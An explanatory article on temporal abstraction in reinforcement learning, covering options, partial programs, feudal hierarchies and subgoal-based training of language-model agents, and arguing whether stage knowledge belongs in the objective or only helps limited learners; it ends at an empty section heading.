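# Temporal abstraction in reinforcement learning as prior knowledge in the objective

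## Tasks, policies and objectives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, observes what happens, and after each step receives a number called the reward. A designer chooses the reward so that an agent that collects a lot of it does what the designer wants.

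Designers often know more about a task than their reward conveys, including its stages. A taxi, for example, has to pick up the passenger before it drives to the destination. *Temporal abstraction* means treating a stretch of behaviour that lasts many steps, such as driving to the pick-up point, as one unit. Since the early 1990s researchers have proposed many ways of giving an agent such units, and most of these change either what the agent can choose from or how it trains. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, asked directly whether knowledge of the stages should also enter the objective, the rule by which the designer judges the finished behaviour. They looked at four well-known hierarchical frameworks and found that none of them includes the description of the longer units in the objective for the whole task. They argue that these frameworks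 therefore don't specify how well the agent should learn each unit, or how much each one matters relative to the main goal.

### The decision process

The standard model of a task is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, usually a number just below 1. Each action lasts one time step and is called a *primitive action*, to distinguish it from the longer units of temporal abstraction.

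A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, earlier events have no further effect on what happens next. The designer of a taxi task must therefore include in the state both the taxi's location and whether a passenger is aboard, because what happens at the destination depends on both.

A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Stationary policies depend only on the current state, while others depend on the whole history. Li and Czarnecki note that in a Markov decision process with a single reward function, some stationary policy that assigns one action to each state does as well as any policy can.

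Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Chance can enter through the environment and through the policy, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The usual score of a policy is therefore its expected return:

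J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here E is the average over the trajectories that π produces from the task's starting states. A reward function of this form is called a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

The *value function* v_π(s) is the same expectation, but starting from state s. It satisfies a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state after it. Suppose the only reward is 1, for the step that enters the goal, and γ = 0.9. Under a policy that walks straight to the goal, states one, two and three steps away have values 1, 0.9 and 0.81. An agent that knows the best achievable values can act optimally without further guidance by taking, in each state, the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted next value.

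### Objectives as rankings of policies

J is one of several ways to specify what a designer wants. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them by separating the environment from the objective specification. The environment consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting distribution. The objective specification ranks all the policies in that environment, so that any two can be compared and the comparisons are consistent. A reward function with a discount factor does this through J, ranking π₁ at least as high as π₂ exactly when J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂). In this sense, a *global objective* is the rule that ranks complete policies for the whole task, whether or not the ranking comes from a reward function.

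A task may need to rank policies as well as identify the best one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy but doesn't rank the others. An agent that stands still forever and an agent that walks into the fire are both suboptimal, but the designer surely minds the second more. Abel and colleagues let a task be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories.

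They also separate deciding what the task is from the designer's next step, finding a signal, usually reward, that conveys the task to the agent. Following earlier work, Abel and colleagues distinguish reward that defines the task from reward that serves as "bread crumbs" to make the task easier to learn. Both kinds look the same in a program, where each is a number that arrives after a step.

### One map, two tasks

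People use temporal abstraction all day. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person moves muscles every few milliseconds while also deciding what to eat for lunch or what to do next in a career. When planning lunch, a person treats "walk to the canteen" as a single step and doesn't plan the muscle contractions it involves.

Li and Czarnecki use a small example to show that a unit of this kind can relate to a task in two different ways. The example has a start state s₀, a goal state s₁ and a set of intermediate states ψ between them. The agent could learn to go from s₀ to ψ, from ψ to s₁, or from s₀ to s₁ by any route, whether or not it passes through ψ.

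In the first reading, the agent is a taxi that starts at s₀ and must pick up a passenger at ψ before driving to the destination s₁, so passing through ψ is part of the task. In the second reading, the agent is navigating a maze and ψ is only a rule of thumb, a landmark that may help it explore. The agent still succeeds if it reaches s₁ without passing through ψ.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the direct route from s₀ to s₁ takes 6 steps and the route through ψ takes 10, with γ = 0.9. In both tasks, the only reward is 1 for the step that enters s₁, but the taxi receives it only if the passenger is aboard.

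| Policy | J in the maze | J for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, 6 steps | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0 |
| Route through ψ, 10 steps | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 |

The two columns have the same streets and distances but rank the two policies in opposite order. A *subgoal* is an intermediate state or event that the designer marks as worth reaching. For the taxi, ψ is a *requirement*, a subgoal that must be reached for the task to be done. In the maze, ψ is a *hint*, a subgoal that only helps the agent find a good policy. Whether ψ is a requirement or a hint depends on what the designer wants, so it can't be determined by studying the map.

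### Why designers supply structure

J ranks the policies, but the reward is often too sparse for an agent to learn which one is best without help. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, mentions robot manipulation tasks in which success registers only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. An agent that begins by moving at random may never complete the sequence, and until it does, it has no reward with which to tell better policies from worse ones.

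Klissarov and colleagues describe how structure helps with three standard difficulties: exploration, credit assignment and transfer. Exploration is the problem of which experience to collect. Structure lets an agent aim for subgoals that are closer than the end of the task, and commit to a course of action for many steps instead of dithering. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions led to an outcome. With structure, the agent can pass credit or blame back over a few long units instead of hundreds of single steps. Transfer is the reuse of what the agent has learned, and structure lets it carry a skill such as opening doors from one task to the next.

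All of this depends on the structure fitting the task. They warn that a poorly matched decomposition can slow learning or leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have found without help. This could easily happen in the maze above if the designer relied too heavily on the landmark.

### Three places to put the knowledge

A designer who knows about ψ can build that knowledge into the set of behaviours available to the agent, the training signal, or the global objective.

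To change the behaviours, the designer gives the agent ready-made units such as "go to ψ" and "go from ψ to s₁". The best-known version is *options*, which are temporally extended actions with their own policy and stopping rule. Klissarov and colleagues state that primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy, while a fixed set of options may exclude it. The agent therefore loses nothing in principle if it keeps its primitive actions alongside the units, but if the units replace the primitive actions, some policies become unreachable.

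The designer can change the training signal by adding a term to the reward, such as a bonus at ψ. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's reward and F is the addition, but the designer still evaluates it on R alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the agent's internal reward be an entirely different function, which the designer chooses solely to make the resulting behaviour score well on the designer's own reward.

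A designer changes the global objective by changing the ranking of policies. One way is to reward the taxi for delivering a passenger rather than just for arriving. Another is to replace the single reward with several objectives, one for each stage, which is roughly what Li and Czarnecki propose with their *micro-objectives*.

### The test of perfect learning

A bonus in the training signal and a term in the objective can be the same line of code. To tell them apart, suppose the agent learns perfectly, with unlimited experience, memory and computing time. If the knowledge would still change which policy counts as best, it belongs to the objective. Otherwise, it is there to help a limited learner. The passenger at ψ belongs to the objective, because an objective that omits the passenger puts the direct route first. The landmark in the maze only helps a limited learner, because with perfect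 learning the direct route is best whether or not anyone mentions ψ.

Experiments by Sorg and colleagues support the view that guidance compensates for an agent's limits. They simulated an agent that hunts for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. An alternative internal reward added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently from its current state, which made it search more systematically. They varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan, from 0 to 9. With no planning, the agent moved at random and did equally badly under both rewards. At intermediate depths the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two or more steps further ahead. From a depth of 8, the agent could foresee the food from anywhere in the grid, so the designer's reward already produced optimal behaviour and no other reward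 could improve on it.

In a second experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 eaten by an agent moving at random. The best internal reward raised this to 0.0745, while an agent that could keep track of where it had already looked reached 0.1153. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on trying actions not taken recently. The designer's goal was still for the agent to eat worms, and this reward led to the most worms eaten by an agent that could not remember where it had looked.

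Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains from a separate internal reward. If an agent already finds the policy that scores highest on the designer's reward, another reward cannot improve that score.

The test identifies the policy that the objective ranks best, which may not be the policy the agent learns. Suppose the designer of the maze removes the primitive actions and leaves only the units that run through ψ. A perfect learner will then settle on the 10-step route, which scores 0.39, although the direct route still scores 0.59. The designer has put the best policy out of reach without changing the objective. Similarly, an ill-chosen bonus can lead an agent that trains on R + F to a policy that is worse as measured by R.

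The answer also depends on what the objective already contains. If the taxi is rewarded only for reaching s₁, adding the pick-up changes the best policy. If it is rewarded for delivering the passenger and the state records who is aboard, the objective already requires the pick-up. Separately telling the agent to head for ψ is then only a hint, though ψ is still necessary.

Finally, the test covers only the top of the ranking. A designer of the maze might prefer an agent that finds the landmark and then gets lost to one that never leaves the start. J is 0 for both, so acting on this preference would change the global objective without changing the best policy. Such changes can matter in practice because training often cannot reach an optimal policy, and the agent ends up with one lower in the ranking. This is partly why Subramani and colleagues compare whole orderings and not just optimal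 policies.

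## Options and partial programs: knowledge in the set of behaviours

A designer can put knowledge into the set of behaviours by giving the agent ready-made behaviours to choose from, or by writing part of its program and leaving it to learn the rest. Researchers developed both methods in the late 1990s. Neither method changes the reward function, and neither changes the objective as long as the agent keeps its primitive actions. If the agent loses them, it is harder to say whether the objective has changed.

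### What an option is

The usual ready-made unit is the *option*. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it by three components:

- an initiation set, I, which contains the states where the option may start;
- a policy, π, which chooses primitive actions while the option is running;
- a stopping rule, β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends on arriving there.

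"Between MDPs and semi-MDPs" (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the example of an option for opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends when the door is open. Limiting where an option can start also saves the designer work. If a robot's docking option can start only where the battery charger is in sight, it doesn't need a policy for the rest of the building.

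A primitive action is also an option under this definition, one that lasts exactly one step and always chooses the same action. The agent can therefore choose from a single set containing both primitive actions and multi-step options.

Some options have to keep track of time, for example to give up on a stuck door after 20 steps. Sutton and colleagues therefore let an option's policy and stopping rule depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but on nothing before that.

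Agents usually run options by *call-and-return*:

1. In state s, a higher-level policy picks one of the options that may start there.
2. The option's policy picks a primitive action. The environment moves to a new state, s′, and the agent receives a reward.
3. The option ends with probability β(s′). If it doesn't end, the agent goes back to step 2.
4. When the option ends, the higher-level policy picks again, from the options that may start in the new state.

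Together, the higher-level policy and its options form a policy over primitive actions, because they determine the probability of each action. This combined policy usually depends on more than the current state. For example, a robot arm holding a cup just above a table will raise it while running "pick up" and lower it while running "put down". J still applies to the combined policy because it is computed only from the trajectories a policy produces and the rewards along them, without reference to the options.

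### An option as one long action

To choose well between options, an agent has to predict what each of them leads to. Sutton and colleagues use two predictions for every option o and starting state s. The reward model is the expected discounted reward collected while the option runs:

r(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the option's first step and k is the number of steps it lasts, which can vary from one run to the next. The transition model combines where the option ends with how long it takes to get there:

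p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × P(the option ends in s′ after k steps)

The factor γᵏ makes these numbers add up to less than 1. An option that is certain to reach s′ but takes a long time correctly gets a low p, because any reward after s′ comes later.

With both models, the agent can compare options by the same kind of recursion that it uses for primitive actions. If O is the set of options it may choose from, the best value it can get from state s is

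v_O(s) = maxₒ [ r(s, o) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, o) v_O(s′) ]

where the maximum runs over the options that may start in s.

For example, suppose that the landmark ψ in the maze lies 4 steps from the start and 6 steps from the goal, on the 10-step route. The option "go to ψ" earns nothing on the way, so its r is 0, and its p is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The option "go from ψ to the goal" earns 1 on its sixth step, so its r is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The agent can then compute the value of the start by looking ahead twice, as 0 + 0.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.39, which equals J for the route computed over all 10 steps.

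A *semi-Markov decision process* extends an ordinary Markov decision process to allow actions of different lengths. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, an expected discounted reward and a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. Sutton and colleagues show that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, provided the agent runs each option to its end.

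The environment's next state and reward depend only on its current state and the agent's action. An option chooses actions and decides when to stop based only on what has happened since it started. So, given the option and its starting state, earlier events make no difference to where it will end, when it will end, or how much reward it will collect. Both models are therefore well defined, and older results about semi-Markov processes apply, including guarantees that standard planning and learning methods converge to v_O.

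An agent that plans with correct models of its options will obtain, on average, the value it planned for. Planning methods that simplify a task by merging states generally can't guarantee this. But the guarantee concerns v_O, and an agent with finer control might do better.

### Planning in four rooms

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the gain with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways one cell wide. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The designer supplies eight options, two for each room, which take the agent to one of the room's two exits by a shortest path. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.9.

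They planned by value iteration, which starts from a guess at the value of every cell and repeatedly recomputes each value from those of the cells that can follow it. In the first task, the goal was a hallway cell. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most of the grid still had its starting value of 0. With the hallway options, values were accurate throughout the rooms next to the goal after one sweep and across the whole grid after two, by which point the agent had an optimal policy. Each sweep also took less computation, because each cell had only two options, with two likely outcomes between them, while the four primitive actions could lead to four different cells.

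Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that this case was favourable because the goal lay where some of the options ended. In a second task, they moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could not solve this task because none of them ends there. With the primitive actions added back, values spread cell by cell for the first two sweeps, until they reached a hallway, and then room by room. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere.

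They also tried learning by trial and error, without giving the agent models in advance. In both tasks, agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only hallway options ended up performing worse than the others. The best it could do was run back and forth between hallways until a random slip carried it onto the goal. More experience would not have helped, because no combination of its options included walking up to the goal and stopping.

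### Leaving an option early

Call-and-return commits the agent to an option until the option ends. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can often do better by reconsidering at every step. The agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again from its current state. If choosing again is worth more, it drops the option and chooses again. Sutton and colleagues prove that this modified policy is at least as good as the original from every state, and strictly better from any state where there is some chance of an interruption. Planning has already produced the values, so the improvement takes almost no extra computation.

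The demonstration is a navigation task on a plane, where each primitive action is a move of 0.01 in any direction and each step gives a reward of −1. The designer places seven landmarks, one of them at the goal, and supplies an option for each that heads straight for the landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it. The best policy that runs every option to its end takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as it comes within range, which cuts the corners and reduces the trip to 474 steps. The best policy using only primitive actions takes 425 steps.

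In another of their examples, the agent pushes a weight along a line from position 0 to position 2. One option brings the weight to rest at position 1, and the other takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. Running both to the end takes over 200 steps, many of them spent slowing to a halt at 1 and speeding up again, while the interrupted policy takes 121 steps.

In both tasks the intermediate points were only hints. The weight did not need to stop at position 1, so skipping the stop improved the result without losing anything required. Now suppose a taxi's designer has left the passenger out of the reward, and the option "drive to the destination" can start one street short of the pick-up point. The interrupted policy turns off at that street and arrives sooner, without the passenger. Under that reward this is an improvement, as the theorem guarantees. If the reward does require a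 passenger, turning off early gains nothing, so the agent carries on to the pick-up.

### Partial programs

Options add to the choices available to an agent. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, instead restrict what the agent may do with a *hierarchical abstract machine*, a program that leaves some decisions open. The program is always in one of four kinds of state. An action state carries out a primitive action, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the machine that called it. In a choice state there are several ways to continue, and the agent has to learn which is best.

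The designer decides how much the program constrains the agent's behaviour. For example, the simple program "repeatedly choose right or down" rules out every policy that ever goes up or left. A program without choice states specifies the behaviour completely, so the agent has nothing to learn.

Parr and Russell tested a three-level program in a maze of about 3,600 states, with corridors full of obstacles. The top level chooses a compass direction at each intersection. The middle level moves along the corridor and, when it meets an obstacle, chooses among four strategies, two that back away from the obstacle and two that follow the wall around it. The bottom level turns the strategies into primitive moves. Backing away works on every obstacle in this maze but can waste time, while following the wall is quicker but fails on obstacles that curve inward. The designer writes both kinds of strategy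 into the program, and the agent learns where to use each.

To find the best way to fill in the choices, Parr and Russell combine the program and the environment into a single decision process, in which each state pairs a program state with an environment state. Rewards come only from primitive actions, as in the original task. They show that an optimal policy for the combined process gives the best policy for the original task among those the program allows. They also drop every pair in which the program has no choice, which leaves a much smaller semi-Markov process with the same solution.

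Constructing this smaller process took 866 seconds and solving it took 185, for a total of less than a quarter of the 4,544 seconds needed to solve the original task. The comparison is between a good policy found with the program and the optimal policy found without it. The gap was wider for learning by trial and error. An agent with the program needed 270,000 steps to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, reached after 9,000,000. Even after 20,000,000 steps, Q-learning had not caught up with the agent that had the program. Parr and Russell point out that the speed-up reflects the knowledge in the program, and here the designer had supplied a great deal.

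Later work calls the solution they find *hierarchically optimal*, meaning that no other policy the hierarchy allows has a higher expected return on the whole task. Recursive optimality requires only that each subtask be solved as well as possible by its own reward. In the four rooms with the goal in mid-room, the agent had only hallway options, so its hierarchically optimal policy was to run between hallways, relying on a slip to reach the goal. A hierarchically optimal policy can therefore be poor, and how poor depends on what the designer left out of the hierarchy.

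Earlier methods attached fixed values to subgoals, but Parr and Russell note that it can be difficult to work out how a subgoal's value relates to the whole problem. They therefore restrict behaviour instead. The designer of a partial program specifies which behaviours are worth considering, and the agent learns to choose between them from the task's own reward, so the designer does not have to assign values to subgoals.

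### Exclusion and the objective

Options added to the primitive actions do not count as part of the objective under the test of perfect learning. Every policy that uses them is also a policy over primitive actions, so adding them does not change the optimal values, as Sutton and colleagues note.

Removing the primitive actions, by contrast, can make the best policy unavailable, as it did with the direct route in the maze. Under the definitions that Subramani and colleagues use, this exclusion isn't part of the objective, because the available actions belong to the environment. Removing some of them leaves fewer policies, and J ranks those in the same order as before.

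Someone could object that this is only a difference in notation, because a restricted menu is a hard constraint and therefore part of what the designer is asking for. The designer could leave every primitive action in place and instead give a score of minus infinity to each policy outside the allowed set. A perfect learner would then behave exactly as it does with the shorter menu. The taxi makes the objection more persuasive. Suppose its reward counts only arrival, but its menu contains only "go to the pick-up point" and "drive from the pick-up point to the destination". The taxi will go to the pick-up point on every trip, even though its reward doesn't depend on collecting a passenger.

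The equivalence holds only while no policy outside the menu has to be evaluated. An agent that interrupts its options follows policies that the original menu didn't contain. Sutton and colleagues count this as an improvement, which makes sense only if the menu was never a constraint in the objective. If policies outside the menu had scored minus infinity, the 474-step route would have been the worst possible result instead of a better one. The equivalence also fails for an agent that never had the menu, such as a human driver who goes straight to the destination without the passenger. The taxi's reward function ranks this driver above the taxi. If the designer disagrees, the objective has left out a requirement to pick up the passenger, and the omission went unnoticed because the menu enforced the pick-up.

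Menus also differ from requirements because they restrict what the agent may attempt, whereas a requirement concerns what happens, for example that the passenger gets in. The option "go to the pick-up point" may time out in traffic three streets away. If the next option can start there, the agent can drive on without the passenger and still have used only permitted options. Conversely, a menu can exclude behaviour that nobody objects to, because the designer didn't think of it. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Without finer control, the robot can't get through.

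Excluding a behaviour works like a hard constraint for one agent in one environment. The exclusion belongs to the objective only if the designer would also object to the behaviour in an agent capable of it. Even then, it expresses the preference crudely, because it can only allow or forbid a behaviour. Li and Czarnecki's complaint that hierarchical frameworks don't specify how much each unit matters relative to the main goal applies fully to exclusions.

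### When options slow learning down

If adding options to the primitive actions can't change the best policy, the case for them rests on how quickly they help an agent find it. The empirical results are less favourable than the four-rooms example suggests.

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, reused the four-rooms grid with slightly more reliable moves, a start in the upper-left room and a goal near the lower-right corner. They compared four agents over 50 runs each. The first used ordinary Q-learning. The second had four options from the beginning, each of which already followed the best route to one of the doorways from anywhere in the grid. The third received the same options after 20 episodes. The fourth had them from the beginning but could not start them in the room with the goal.

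The second agent did worst because its options hindered exploration, although they were correct and it kept every primitive action. Until an agent first finds the goal, all its estimates are 0 and it wanders at random. Whenever this agent picked an option, it walked to a doorway, at least five steps from the goal. To find the goal, it needed an unbroken run of primitive actions that led there, and the chance of such a run shrinks exponentially with the distance. The other two agents with options learned faster than Q-learning. One had by then learned enough not to pick an option near the goal, and the other couldn't start one there.

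A common remedy for aimless wandering is optimism, where the agent assumes that every untried action is excellent and keeps trying each one until the results lower its estimate. Jong and colleagues found that optimism removed both the harm and the benefit of options. Agents with and without options learned at the same speed, even when one had an extra option that led straight to the goal. An optimistic agent settles on the best choice in a state only after finding all the others to be worse, and having options doesn't remove any of those trials.

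Taking primitive actions away did help. One agent used only options until it reached the last room and only primitive actions once inside. It learned very quickly because it had to make decisions only in the doorways and the last room, instead of in all 104 cells. An agent that also kept its options in the last room again had the problem of walking off to a doorway. To build the faster agent, the designer had to know which room held the goal. Restricting what the agent can do thus produced the fastest learning, but it also risks excluding the best policy.

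Jong and colleagues also cast doubt on some earlier evidence for options. Many studies had introduced options partway through learning and trained them by experience replay, which updates the agent's estimates again from stored experience. Jong and colleagues gave one agent the correct doorway subgoals after 20 episodes and trained its options by replay. They gave another agent the same amount of replay at the same point, but no options. Both agents improved by the same amount, so replay accounted for all of the gain in this task.

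### Where the gains come from

The later experiments that made hierarchy look indispensable used simulated robots controlled by neural networks rather than small grids. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied four tasks in which a four-legged robot has to get round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, in one case through a maze. Non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress on any of the tasks in 10 million steps, while hierarchical agents did well. In the best hierarchical agent, a higher level sets a target position every 10 steps and a lower level learns to move the robot's joints to reach it.

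Such a gap has two broad explanations. Training may be easier, because the higher level makes fewer and more meaningful decisions, so it is simpler to tell which of them led to reward. Or exploration may be better, because a robot that heads for one position after another covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

To separate hierarchy's benefits for training from its benefits for exploration, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one and gave it 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. The ordinary agent could therefore benefit from the exploration but not from any advantage in training. It came close to the hierarchical agent on every task, with a slight drop in the corridor, as long as each update used the rewards from several steps. Three steps worked best. An ordinary agent with multi-step updates but without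 the hierarchical agent's experience made almost no progress.

They then looked for ways to explore equally well without any hierarchy. In one method, two ordinary agents take turns controlling the robot for several steps at a time. One pursues the task and the other heads for random positions. In the second method, five agents that all pursue the task take turns. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, and they failed on different ones. A higher level that made the decisions did not matter, but persistence over time did, since switching control every few steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

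These results fit the view that units of behaviour make up for a learner's limits. The agent needed help finding useful experience, but once it had that experience, it could learn the task without the hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the hierarchies and tasks they tested. They kept the length of each unit fixed and didn't examine whether skills transfer to new tasks.

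The theoretical case for hierarchy is clearest when an agent can reuse what it learns. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) considers environments that contain many smaller decision processes with similar rewards and transitions, such as an office tower with dozens of floors that share a layout. An agent that knows which parts match can apply what it learns on one floor to all the others. Wen and colleagues analyse an agent that keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment, draws a model from it, and acts as if that model were true. They bound its regret, the reward it loses while learning compared with an agent that behaves optimally from the start, and show that it learns efficiently when the structure repeats. They also give conditions under which planning with options built from the repeated parts takes little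 computation and comes close to the optimum. Because these results depend on repetition, they don't justify dividing up a task whose stages have nothing in common.

### Subgoals in language-model agents

Reinforcement learning is now a routine part of training large language models, mostly without any hierarchy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that PPO and GRPO dominate current practice. Neither method divides behaviour into longer units. The survey places hierarchical methods in a category for other frameworks, along with multi-agent learning.

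*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the ideas behind options to a language model that acts in an environment over many turns. At each turn, the model receives a description of the current situation and its previous subgoal. It first writes whether to keep or switch the subgoal, then the subgoal itself in words, and then a primitive action such as opening a drawer. If it keeps the subgoal, it copies the old one. For the task of cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, the subgoals might be to find the cup, to clean it and to put it away. The same model serves as the higher-level policy, the option policies and the stopping rule, and all of them learn together.

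The designer supplies much less here than in the four rooms. The model gets no list of options or subgoals, only the assumption that behaviour comes in stretches with a purpose, and it must learn from the task's reward which purposes are useful. Early in training it switched subgoals more and more often, but later it kept each one for several turns.

Training follows the same division. For each decision, the agent estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the decision turned out than expected. It judges an action by the rewards up to the end of the current subgoal, plus the estimated value of the situation at that point. It judges a subgoal by all the rewards collected during and after it. It judges the decision to switch by comparing the value of choosing a new subgoal with the value of continuing under the old one. Sutton and colleagues use the same comparison to decide when to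 interrupt an option.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text-based household where the agent does chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where it must buy a product that matches a description. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The strongest earlier method, GiGPO, estimates advantages for single steps by comparing what happened after the same situation in different attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

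| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

Some of the largest gains came on chores with several dependent stages. When the task was to find two objects and put both away, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 95.5% of the time when trained with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO. HiPER also trained faster, passing 80% success on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

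Part of the improvement came from asking the model to write down a subgoal. Peng and colleagues gave the other training methods the same output format, using the smaller model on ALFWorld. Before any training, the format lowered the success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%. After training, it raised the rate from 68.2% to 81.3% with PPO and from 86.7% to 91.1% with GiGPO, but made little difference with GRPO. HiPER's 95.3% is 14 points above PPO with the same format, which suggests that assigning credit subgoal by subgoal also helps. This is in tension with Nachum and colleagues' finding that hierarchical training added little beyond multi-step rewards, but the two results aren't directly comparable. In HiPER, each round of training also changes the agent's later experience, and Peng and colleagues didn't run a second agent on shared experience to separate the two effects.

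HiPER uses the usual objective, the expected discounted sum of the task's own rewards. Peng and colleagues prove that, with exact value estimates and no shortcuts in estimating returns, their training signal points on average in the direction that increases this sum. The model still chooses a primitive action at every turn and could in principle ignore its subgoals, so the format doesn't rule out any behaviour. The subgoals are therefore hints by the test of perfect learning. The model has to clean the cup only because the household task counts as done when a clean cup is in the cabinet. If it says it will clean the cup and then does something else, it loses reward only if this makes it do worse on the task.

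## Subtasks with rewards of their own

Each hallway option in the four rooms came with a ready-made policy. Often a designer can name a stage of the task but can't write a policy for it. The designer of a taxi task knows that the taxi has to reach the passenger, but not which way it should turn on every square. The agent then has to learn that policy, and the task's own reward is often too sparse for it to learn from.

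A *subtask reward*, or pseudo-reward, trains one option or subtask and is separate from the reward for the whole task. Subtask rewards do not change J, but they change what each part of the agent learns. The combined policy can be far from optimal even when every part has learned its own subtask perfectly.

### Managers and sub-managers

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* describes an early and extreme version of this idea. Their agent is a hierarchy of learners called managers. Each manager sets a task for the one below it and rewards or punishes it for the result. Only the lowest level acts in the environment.

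Dayan and Hinton impose two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, even if the order was mistaken or doesn't help the levels above. A sub-manager that fails to carry out its order gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve what the manager wanted. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the agent has ever reached the overall goal. Under *information hiding*, each manager receives only as much detail about the state as its own decisions require, and a sub-manager has no access to its manager's goal.

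They tested the agent in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, divided into quarters, with each quarter divided again, and so on. Each region had a manager. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy can order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current region. It learns from the outcome only if every level below did as ordered, because otherwise the outcome isn't evidence about the order.

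At first the feudal agent did worse than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on commands that the lower levels could not carry out, but later it learned much faster. Once a high-level manager treated another part of the maze as the goal's location, the lower levels could take the agent straight there. This also happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. The agent was slow to abandon the old location, but it could still navigate the maze. They had done little to tune either method, so they advise caution in interpreting the results.

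The finished agent also made some poor moves. On one square near a barrier, it went north when south was better, which Dayan and Hinton attribute to how they had divided the maze. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) later presented a neural-network version in which a Manager sets abstract goals for a Worker and makes decisions on a slower time scale.

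Reward hiding also limits what a subtask reward can express. If a manager orders the taxi to drive to the destination with nobody aboard, the sub-manager still earns its full reward on arrival. The manager can learn that the order was a mistake only if its own reward depends on the passenger. If the top level is rewarded for arrival alone and can skip the pick-up, a perfect learner will skip it, however large the reward inside the pick-up subtask. A subtask reward can teach the agent how to carry out a suggested stage, but it can't make that stage required, because the rewards higher up determine whether the stage happens at all.

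### The taxi's task graph

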